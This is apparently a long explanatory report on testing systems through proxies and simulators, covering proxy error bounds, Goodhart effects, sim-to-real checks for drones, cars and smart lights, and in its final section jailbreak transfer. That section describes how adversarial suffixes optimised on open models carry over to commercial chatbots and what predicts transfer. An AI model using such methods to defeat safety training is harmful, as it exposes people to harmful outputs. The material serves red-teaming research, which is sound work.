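The proof uses only the errors at p and w. The tester can measure the error at p with one real run but doesn't know which input w is, so the guarantee requires a limit on the error at every allowed input. Real runs can establish this limit only if the error changes slowly between the tested inputs. If the error is at most 0.2 at every tested input and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and every allowed input is within 0.1 of a tested one, then the limit e is 0.3. The number of runs needed grows exponentially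 with the number of values in an input. For the satellite's 64 temperature values, a grid with ten settings per value would have 10⁶⁴ points.

Small errors in a proxy's scores are sufficient for it to pick the right input, but not necessary. A proxy that doubles every score has large errors but still picks the right input, because it keeps the inputs in order. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) gives the exact condition. A proxy's choice is within a given tolerance of the best in every set of candidates if and only if the proxy never reverses the order of two candidates whose real values differ by more than that tolerance. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) applies the idea by training proxies to rank candidates correctly instead of predicting their scores.

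### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose there are 1,000 allowed inputs with real stress spread evenly from 0 to 8. The proxy is exactly right on 999 of them but gives a score of 10 to the input whose real stress is 0. Its average error is only 0.01, and its R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a model explains, is 0.98 out of 1. Yet a perfect search of this proxy returns the least stressful input. The largest error, e, is 10, so the 2e bound only guarantees a result within 20 of the real worst case, which is true of every input because real stress only ranges from 0 to 8.

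Ma and Zhao prove that this can happen however close R² is to 1, and they also found large differences between proxies with similar error rates. In one of their tests, the proxy predicted how well a classifier would perform with various settings. They trained two versions of the proxy by the same recipe, and each overestimated about 25% of all settings by more than the tolerance. When they used each version to pick the candidate with the highest predicted performance from 1,000 random ones, one version never overestimated its pick by that much and the other always did.

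For some problems, a tester can also realistically collect enough samples to get a low average error, but not enough to find the best input. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem by Balkanski and Singer about a family of convex functions with values from 0 to 1. An algorithm can easily minimise these functions if it can query them freely, but no algorithm limited to a fixed set of random samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the size of the input. The location of the minimum depends on details of the function that barely affect its values on typical inputs, so a model can predict almost every sample well without learning those details.

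Qian and colleagues prove that for certain problems and search methods, including gradient descent on convex functions, the proxy only has to be accurate at the points the search visits, rather than everywhere. But a tester usually has to run the search to learn which points it visits, so they can only check the proxy's accuracy afterwards or by alternating between searching and checking.

Ma and Zhao propose such a check. The tester repeatedly draws a new set of candidates, uses the proxy to choose one candidate, and runs it on the real system. If about 300 runs reveal no large overestimate, the tester can be 95% confident that the proxy badly overestimates no more than 1% of the candidates chosen this way. Running random candidates instead could take about 30,000 runs to give the same assurance for sets of 100, because a single badly overestimated candidate in a set may be the one chosen.

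This check can still miss a proxy that underestimates the worst inputs. In a second version, the tester also runs one random candidate per round and records how often that candidate clearly beats the proxy's choice. With 120 rounds, that rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how much value the proxy's choices actually lost, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between R² and the same loss was as low as 0.33. Either check applies only to one fitted proxy and one way of generating candidates, so the tester has to repeat it after refitting the proxy.

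### What one-sided error provides

If the proxy is an over-approximation, meaning that it never underestimates stress, then

f(p) ≤ max f ≤ g(p).

The proxy alone gives the upper bound, and a single real run at p gives the lower bound, so the tester doesn't need to know how large the proxy's error is at other inputs. The gap between the two bounds is the proxy's error at p.

The interval may be too wide to be useful. For the merged network in the two-input example, it runs from 0 to 4, although the real maximum is 1. Refining the over-approximation can lower the upper end, and each run of the real network may raise the lower end.

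If the error is at most e in both directions, we also know that the real maximum is at most g(p) + e. With g(p) = 7 and e = 1, the real stress never exceeds 8.

A proxy that never overestimates stress can show that an input is harmful before the tester runs it. If the proxy scores an input at 9, the real stress is at least 9. But the real maximum could be far higher, at an input that the proxy underestimates.

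Proxies fitted to data rarely have either property on every input. Ma and Zhao prove a weaker, statistical guarantee. If a proxy overestimates the score by more than a tolerance t on at most a fraction p of candidates, then the candidate it picks from N random ones has a true score of at least its predicted score minus t, with probability at least 1 − Np. With p = 0.1% and N = 100, that probability is at least 90%. With N = 1,000, the bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing.

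### The selection effect

Even a proxy whose errors average zero tends to overestimate the input it ranks highest. An input can rank first because it is stressful, because the proxy overestimates it, or both, so part of the top input's score is usually error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decisions of all kinds. People who choose the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates should expect its actual value to fall short of that estimate.

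In the simplest case, three options are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so the true value of the option with the highest estimate is on average 0.85 below that estimate. This average shortfall drops to 0.54 when the options' true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper.

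Suppose a proxy search covers 1,000 inputs whose real stress follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's score for each input is its real stress plus an independent error from the same distribution. The highest real stress among the inputs averages 3.24. The proxy's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Stress and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the input with the highest score has an average real stress of about 2.29, compared with 3.24 for the real worst case.

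| | Average stress |
|---|---|
| Proxy's score for its top input | 4.6 |
| Real stress of that input | 2.3 |
| Highest real stress among the proxy's top 20 | 3.1 |
| Highest real stress among all 1,000 | 3.2 |

The input that the proxy ranks worst causes about 70% of the highest real stress available. Running the proxy's top 20 inputs on the real system recovers most of the difference, and those 20 include the real worst case about 60% of the time. A later section covers how to divide a budget between proxy and real runs.

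Searching more candidates increases both the real stress of the selected input and the amount by which the proxy overestimates it. With a million candidates, the top-scoring input has an average score of 6.9 and an average real stress of 3.4, while the highest real stress available is 4.9. Ma and Zhao prove that when errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate for the top-scoring of N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N). This limit rises by only about 41% between a thousand candidates and a million.

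Smith and Winkler propose reducing the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options vary. In the example, this halves every score, so the tester predicts 2.3 for the top input, which is correct on average. But the order of the scores stays the same, so the search still returns the same input. The adjustment improves the choice only if the proxy is more reliable for some inputs than for others, because it then reduces the less reliable scores more. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same effect in randomised experiments, concludes that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

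### Goodhart's law and unfamiliar inputs

The selection effect is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this form "regressional" and distinguishes it from "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimisation leads into a region where the relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

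The difference matters because a proxy can have no error on the data and still fail in the extremal way. Suppose a computer's temperature rises by 1 degree per unit of load up to a load of 60. Above that, a protective circuit slows the processor, and the rise is only half the load. A tester has recorded runs with loads from 0 to 40, and the fitted proxy, g(x) = x, matches every run exactly. If the tester allows loads up to 100, the proxy's worst case is a load of 100, where it predicts a rise of 100 degrees. The real rise there is 50 degrees, and the real worst case is a load of 60, where the temperature rises by 60 degrees.

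Bayesian adjustment based on the recorded errors wouldn't help, because they are all 0. Running the proxy's top 20 inputs would also miss the worst case if all 20 have loads near 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour changes sharply beyond the familiar range.

### Errors that are occasionally enormous

The selection effect can also be much worse than in the normal example if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Numerical faults in a proxy could produce such errors, for example when a simulated quantity grows out of control.

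Suppose real stress is standard normal, but one input in 10,000 has an error above 50. If an input scores 50 on the proxy, almost all of that score must be error, because real stress exceeds 5 in only about one in 3.5 million inputs. The input's real stress is probably ordinary. If errors were also normal, stress and error would contribute more evenly to a high score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both cases. It examines how the average true value of the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true value and sufficiently light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound, this average grows without bound. If the errors are independent but have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, it falls back to the average over all options, so selecting by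 the proxy gives no average improvement in the limit.

Optimising a proxy can even be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useful ("benign") to useless ("weak") to harmful ("strong") as the error's tail grows heavier.

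El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, under which selecting the top 1% by a proxy requires a correlation of 0.99995 between the proxy and the goal. By the same rule, selecting the top input out of 1,000 would require 0.9999995.

A tester may not be able to tell which case applies, because a few hundred real runs will probably not include an error that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found mostly light-tailed scores. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but doubt that the errors are independent of the answers' true quality. Capping the scores would limit the influence of a huge error, but the tester would then have to choose among all the inputs tied at the cap.

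### Designs that exploit a learned model

Engineers face the same problem when they look for a better protein, material or robot using only past measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. The usual method fits a neural network to the recorded designs and their scores, then changes a design step by step to raise the predicted score. Kim and colleagues warn of "objective hacking", in which the search exploits the network's errors in regions without data.

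*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows that plain search on a learned model can do better or worse than the existing data, depending on the task. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the paper reports the true score of the best one. For the body of a four-legged robot, plain search scored only 0.293, while the best design already in the data scored 0.565. On a superconductor task, plain search improved on the data, from 0.399 to 0.518.

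A more recent test, *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), used aircraft wings, each described by 38 numbers. Its learned model estimated a wing's performance in about a second, while a detailed airflow simulation took about 30 processor-core hours. One method searched the learned model and then simulated its top 32 designs. At a medium load, only 26% of those simulations returned a valid score. The others failed, often because the program couldn't build a usable grid around the wing. The model had learned only from successful simulations, and it often gave high scores to shapes on which the simulation failed.

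The simulation, rather than the wings, caused some of these failures. When allowed more grid layers, the program could build a grid for 605 of 1,913 wings on which it had failed before. An unusual test input may likewise crash a simulator without revealing anything about the real system.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the search near known data can prevent extremal errors. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) does this with a limit whose strength adjusts during the search. Staying near known data is a particular drawback for a tester, because the worst failures may be far from it. In the computer example, keeping loads at or below 40 would rule out the false prediction at 100, but also the real worst case at 60.

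A limit on the average distance from known behaviour can also be too weak. Developers who train a language model to maximise a score often penalise the average difference between its outputs and the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original, by very rarely producing extremely overrated outputs. A separate limit on each input would prevent this.

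A pessimistic proxy gives low scores to unfamiliar inputs. Trabucco and colleagues train theirs by searching the model for inputs with high predicted scores, lowering its predictions there and raising them on the recorded data. Their method averaged 0.985 on a normalised scale over seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain search. If the penalty is too strong, however, the search never leaves the data. In stress testing, where a high score means a stressful input, a pessimistic proxy rates unfamiliar inputs as less stressful. This is roughly the opposite of an over-approximation, so a low maximum on the proxy is no evidence that the real system is safe.

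An ensemble combines several proxies, and the search uses their average or lowest score. An input must then look stressful on most or all of them, which filters out errors that only one makes. In Trabucco and colleagues' tests, ensembles scored 0.852 with the average and 0.829 with the lowest score, better than a single model but worse than the pessimistic one. Ensembles take more computing, and they don't help with errors that all members share. For example, ten straight lines fitted to the computer's loads from 0 to 40 would all predict 100 degrees at a load of 100. The next section covers ensembles of independently built simulators, which may share fewer errors.

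Refinement uses real runs to correct the proxy where the search has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that these corrections should also change where the search goes next. When they used each simulation result to choose the next design from a fixed list, 27% of simulations were valid, almost the same as without feedback. The share rose to 77% when the results also guided how new designs were created. The method then recommended a valid wing in all ten searches instead of four, and these wings performed almost the same as the valid wings from the other methods. At a low load, only 4% of simulations in the guided search were valid, although the share was 29% with a different search algorithm and the same feedback.

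Refinement is slow mainly because it needs real runs, which in this case were simulations that took hours each. A tester can't avoid these runs by treating the proxy's own predictions as new measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search that does this reports the wrong answer with certainty, without a single real run. Their rule is that predictions may determine what to try next, but only real runs may support a conclusion. Under this rule, an inaccurate proxy can waste runs without making a conclusion false.

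### Whether any bad input is enough

One objection is that testers rarely need the worst input. They are looking for problems, and an input that makes the real system fail is a problem however they found it. None of the premises at the start of this section has to hold, because running the input once on the real system shows whether it fails.

The objection is right for much everyday testing. A developer who wants to find and repair faults can use any proxy that leads to failures often enough to be worth the effort. Demanding the worst case could even be wasteful. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, with 1,152 candidates, a proxy-guided search used 340 real evaluations to recommend a good candidate without proving that it was the best. Proving that a candidate fell short of the best by at most 5% of the full range took 480,555 evaluations on average, because the method has to measure nearly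 equal candidates many times to tell them apart.

Some decisions depend on the maximum. An engineer choosing how much spare capacity to install needs to know how bad an overload can get, because a mild example could lead them to install too little. A safety case that a system will never exceed a limit is also a claim about the maximum, so it needs an over-approximation or a bound on the proxy's error.

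Comparing two versions of a system raises the same issue. Suppose a search finds a stress of 8 before a repair and 5 afterwards. The repair may have lowered the maximum, or it may have moved the worst case to an input that the proxy underestimates. Using the same proxy and budget for both versions doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the proxy may fit one version better than the other. An upper bound of 6 on the repaired system's real stress would show that the repair lowered the maximum, because the old version reached 8.

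The objection also assumes that the search finds a failure. When no candidate fails on the real system, the tester has nothing to fix, and the developer will probably want to know whether the system is safe. The answer depends on the maximum, even if nobody set out to find it. An over-approximation may be able to provide that answer, but with an ordinary fitted proxy, the tester can say only that this search, with this proxy and budget, found no failure.

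## Simulated failures tested in other simulators and in the physical world

Most of the confirmation rates so far, including Synthify's 96%, come from comparing a proxy with a "real" system that is itself a simulation. A few research groups have repeated simulated tests in the physical world, with a drone, a car and household lights.

### Stressful routes for a drone

Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible and Stressful Trajectory Generation for Mobile Robots*, looked for routes that make a drone stray far from its intended path. They placed 250 waypoints at random in a cube with 30-metre sides, about the size of an outdoor flight cage. There are about 10²⁴ possible routes through ten of these points, so the program uses beam search, which builds routes one waypoint at a time. At each step it extends the five highest-scoring partial routes and scores the results.

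A feasibility check rejects routes that the drone couldn't fly. The program takes the drone's estimated position and speed at the latest waypoint and tries five speeds for each of the four rotors, which gives 625 combinations. Equations of motion convert each combination into forces and then into a position one time step later. The next waypoint must lie within the region that these positions enclose. The check is approximate because it assumes that the drone is level at every waypoint. In two hours, the program produced 85 valid routes of eight waypoints with this check, and none with a cruder check based on top speed alone.

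The stress measure is the drone's largest deviation from its intended path during a flight. Measuring this requires flying the route, so the program uses a score as a proxy. A fitted equation uses the drone's speed before and after each waypoint and the angle of the turn to predict the deviation at that turn, and the route's score is the sum of these predictions. This sum can rank one route above another that has a much larger maximum deviation. For example, nine turns with predicted deviations of 1 metre each score 9, while eight turns of 0.3 metres and one of 6 metres score 8.4.

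For the physical test, the researchers fitted the score to simulated flights of a commercial drone, the Parrot Anafi. In the simulator, high-scoring routes caused 26% more deviation on average than ordinary feasible routes. The increase was similar when the researchers flew both sets outdoors, although wind and satellite positioning errors made the results more variable. The deviation exceeded 4 metres in about 70% of outdoor tests of high-scoring routes, compared with about 30% for ordinary routes. The average outdoor deviation was 4.5 metres for high-scoring routes, which implies roughly 3.6 metres for ordinary ones. The 4-metre threshold lies between these averages, so a modest increase in deviation took many routes past it.

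Hildebrandt and colleagues compare groups of routes and don't state the number of outdoor flights, so their results show that the score favours stressful routes in both settings, but not how often a route with a deviation above 4 metres in the simulator also had one outdoors. The details of a failure could also differ between the simulator and the real flight. On the outdoor route with the largest deviation, the simulated drone climbed to 29.9 metres as planned, while the real one overshot to 31.3 metres, above the top of the test space.

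### A self-driving car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated individual simulated test cases on a track, so their study gives a confirmation rate for simulated failures. The car was a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, and the simulator reproduced the track from laser scans and photographs. In every test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

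About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two failures, three borderline passes with settings close to those of failures, and two passes with settings close only to those of other passes. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian.

| Test case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Closest distances on track (m) | Unsafe runs |
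|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06–6.19 | 2 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58–3.24 | 3 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20–7.89 | 0 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40–14.38 | 0 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94–6.36 | 1 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79–8.50 | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36–9.00 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 were safe (93.3%). These rates are rough. The eight runs covered only two test cases, each of which failed at least once. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% rate would be about 24% to 91%.

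Only one case that passed in simulation led to an unsafe run. It came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Judged by simulated distance alone, this case looked safer than one of the two that the researchers had classed as safe. They considered it borderline because cases with similar settings had failed in simulation, which a tester who looked only at each input's own score would miss.

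Repeated runs of the same case on the track varied widely, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To separate this error from the simulator's, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 units on a measure that combines differences in position and timing, compared with 1 to 4 units between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully capture a slight uphill slope.

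The track recordings also helped explain the failures. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the fault was in planning, typically because the software kept switching between giving way and trying to pass.

Track tests take a lot of work. About eight people spent half a day preparing and another half day on around 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a less laborious check for software that recognises objects. A program searches labelled images from real roads for scenes that match a simulated failure, and the developer then tests the software on those images. In a trial with 700 images and five scenarios, the program found every match that three people had agreed on and several that they had missed. Neither the people nor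 the program found an image of a car cutting in, so this check may be impossible for rare scenarios. The trial measured how accurately the program matched images but did not test whether simulated failures recurred on them.

### Using cheap simulators to guide expensive ones

A detailed driving simulator models the car's sensors and physics, so it represents real driving better but is slow to search. Multi-fidelity search combines it with a faster, less accurate simulator.

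Adaptive stress testing is one search method that can work this way. At each time step of a simulation, a program chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn which sequences of disturbances lead to failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues look for the most likely failure, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, another driver can swerve into a car's lane too late for any software to avoid the crash. They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and reported likely near-collisions to its developers.

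*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the scoring for a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. Each disturbance adds a penalty that grows with its distance from normal behaviour, measured in standard deviations. If the run ends without a collision, the program also receives a penalty of 100,000, plus 10,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. The program therefore learns to cause a collision first, and then to cause one with less unusual behaviour. A collision that needs one disturbance of 5 standard deviations has a penalty of 5, while one that needs three disturbances of 1 standard deviation each has a penalty of 3, so the second scores better.

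This learning can take thousands of simulations. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a way to run most of them in a fast, less detailed simulator. Suppose the fast simulator produces a collision at step 50. The method, called the backward algorithm, might start the detailed simulator from the situation at step 45 and look for a collision in the last five steps. It then starts from step 40, and so on back to the beginning, changing the disturbances where the detailed simulator behaves differently. Spurious failures take little computation to reject because the early attempts are short. The method continues to earlier starting points even after a failed attempt, since the last few steps in the fast simulator may be too unlike any failure in the detailed one.

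In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead choose a simulator separately for each test. They first ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simplified and a detailed simulator. The simplified simulators give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles instead of simulating its sensors, and run a test 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all the matches were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators.

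A classifier then learned to predict from a scenario's settings, such as speeds and distances, whether the verdicts would match. During the search, SimFusion uses the less detailed simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise. The researchers gave each method the same amount of time and checked all reported failures in the detailed simulator. They also tested the fitted-model method of Jodat and colleagues. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search.

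| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Fitted model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the cutting-in scenario, the cheap simulator alone ran about 610 tests per search and produced no confirmed failures. The researchers credit SimFusion's success to the classifier, because SimFusion found 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. But by these figures, even the random version would have found far more failures than the detailed simulator alone, so much of the gain probably comes from using two simulators.

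### Agreement between simulators

A failure in one simulator may come from a quirk of that simulator. On one road with three bends, the same lane-keeping software kept the car in its lane in the Udacity simulator but not in Donkey or BeamNG. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a tool that looks for failures that don't depend on the simulator. It runs each road in two simulators and favours roads where the car strays far from the lane's centre by a similar distance in both.

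The researchers then ran a selection of these failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time. 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and then combines the results, and 47% for a search of a single simulator. The test was stricter for the single-simulator search, because its failures had to recur in two other simulators instead of one.

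Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving software. This assumption is safer if the simulators make independent errors. Suppose two simulators each wrongly pass 20% of the inputs that fail on the real system. Only 4% of those inputs would pass in both simulators if the errors were independent, but 20% would if the errors had the same cause, and the second simulator would then add no information. Udacity and Donkey use the same game engine and both treat the car as a rigid body, so they may well share some errors.

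Requiring simulators to agree can also discard real failures. If a car's laser sensor fails to pick up a pedestrian, a simulator that doesn't model the sensor can't reproduce the failure. In SimFusion's paired tests, at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed simulators also occurred in the less detailed ones. Agreement is more useful between simulators that model the same things in different ways.

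### Agents that use tools and household devices

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software or devices, are also risky to test on real systems. ToolEmu, an early method from 2023, has a language model imitate the agent's tools, for example by writing an email program's response. People then judge which of the agent's failures could realistically occur, so that implausible ones can be removed. ToolEmu's developers also reproduced most of the severe failures from an imitated command-line terminal on a real one. Neither check can reveal failures that the imitation didn't produce.

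Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, asked how often an action that succeeds in simulation fails in a real home. They ran fixed sequences of commands on smart lights and recorded the lights with a camera. In their simulator, all 240 trials passed. The physical result depended on what they checked and when:

| Check | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Software status as soon as the command returned | 240 |
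| Software status after a set delay | 20 |
| The light itself after the same delay, on camera | 42 |
| The light once it had settled | 0 |

At delays from 0.05 seconds, the shortest tested, to 0.25 seconds, every failure the camera recorded involved a light that was slow to go off. Every light eventually reached the right state, so these failures were harmless, but an agent that checks a heater too soon could wrongly conclude that it is off. In 32 further trials, a live AI agent chose the actions. All 32 passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 12 failures.

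The researchers also compared 160 of the stored physical results with those from a second simulator. It runs in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not test the 40 cases with a delay of 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, the two simulators gave the same results, and both passed 21 cases that the camera had recorded as failures. Requiring a case to pass in both simulators reduced the failure rate among passed cases from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded the 40 cases that the second simulator couldn't test. Zhan and colleagues attribute the errors to simulators representing success as a fixed state, when a physical device takes time to change.

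A physical test is stronger evidence than agreement between simulators because it includes effects that nobody thought to model, such as a slow lamp or a slope in the road. But its result applies only to the conditions tested. In 200 trials at two other sites with different equipment, the software status was always correct. The cameras there could not measure timing differences of less than a second, so those trials can't show whether the lights were slow.

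### Why missed failures are hard to count

To count false alarms, a tester runs every predicted failure on the real system and sees how many pass. To count missed failures, the tester has to run inputs that passed on the proxy, and there are usually far more of these. In the simulations by Fremont and colleagues, about 26 cases failed and 1,268 passed. They did 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation, and one was unsafe. If the same rate applied to all the passes, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures, more than three times as many as it found.

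That estimate is unreliable because ten of the 15 runs used borderline cases. The other five runs were all safe, but five runs can't rule out a substantial failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the simulated passes would be unsafe on the track, the researchers would need to run about 300 randomly chosen passes there without an unsafe result. At their pace, this would take eight people about six days and would cover only one kind of encounter with one pedestrian.

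The SimFusion researchers reran a sample of the low-fidelity simulators' passes in high-fidelity simulators. Of these passes, 20% for emergency braking and 16% for the highway scenario turned out to be missed failures. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the search had concentrated on dangerous scenarios. It's unclear whether missed failures or false alarms were more common in the original 592 pairs. According to the main text, missed failures were more common, but the figures in a footnote imply the opposite, with the high-fidelity simulators confirming only 6.5% of the low-fidelity simulator's failures for one driving system and 9.3% for the other.

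Zhan and colleagues could count missed failures directly because switching a light 240 times is easy and safe. They also used earlier trials to predict which approved actions would fail when a door sensor triggered a lamp, an arrangement they had not yet tested physically. Their predictions beat a simpler method, based only on the type of arrangement and the delay, in all eleven test sessions. In seven of the last eight, however, a table of each device's past delays did better than their predictions. Such predictions could help a tester decide which simulated passes most need a physical test.

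The risk in everyday use depends on how often each failing scenario occurs, which a search for dangerous scenarios doesn't measure. Even an exact count of both kinds of error would therefore not give this risk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define it as the probability that a scenario drawn at random from normal operation causes a failure. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure over 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

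## Stress inputs carried from one language model to another

Testers of commercial chatbots usually search an open language model (one with downloadable parameters) because the strongest search methods need the parameters to calculate how each small change to the input would affect the stress measure. A long search on a commercial model also costs money and can get the tester banned. Angell (2026) said in a talk that some testers he knew had received emails from AI companies asking what they were doing.

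Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse.

### What counts as transfer

A jailbreak transfers if the same text works on a target model other than the one the tester searched. Some models answer a harmful request without any jailbreak, so the tester also has to send the target the plain request and compare the answers. For the jailbreak to count as successful, the target's answer must also contain what the request asked for. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, warn that weaker AI models used to score answers often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

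Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on the first attempt and a harmful answer on the second. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to every prompt and had a judge score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1. A jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

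They therefore measured each prompt's strength, which is the average of its ten scores, and its success, which is the highest. A prompt that scores 0 nine times and 1 once has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

### From images to text

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. By 2014 they had found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier name the wrong object, and that the altered image often fooled other classifiers too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported a similar result for text, using open models to optimise suffixes, which are short strings of apparent nonsense that follow a harmful request. The suffixes also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna raised a score for harmful and helpful answers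 by about 24% on four commercial models.

Later results were less consistent, especially for models with heavy safety training. Angell said in his 2026 talk that such suffixes no longer work well on most models. Researchers have since tried to predict which jailbreaks will transfer, and between which models.

### Similar models share more jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt on every model.

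Their measure of similarity uses only harmless prompts. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers recorded the representations of 10,000 harmless prompts about 80% of the way through each model and found the 100 prompts with the closest representations to each one. Two models are similar if they agree on which prompts are neighbours:

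similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either model.

If the two models share 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, there are 140 different neighbours between them, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance and score about 0.005. The researchers rarely saw a similarity above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

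The transfer score measures how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). It is the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Twenty models form 380 pairs if each direction counts separately, but the reported results average the two directions, so they don't show whether transfer is stronger one way than the other.

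Transfer scores tended to rise with similarity. No pair of highly similar models had a low score, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Angell describes the overall correlation as loose. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these (15 pairs), and three were versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers also chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best in their data, so the correlation may be somewhat weaker for new models.

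A high transfer score doesn't guarantee a high confirmation rate. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 prompts work on the target. A tester selects the prompts that are strongest on the proxy, including 80 of the 100 that work on the target and 1,980 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 80 of the 2,060 selected prompts, or about 4%, work on the target, even though the proxy ranked the prompts fairly well. This matters in practice because, as Angell noted, the prompts in the study had a fairly low success rate overall.

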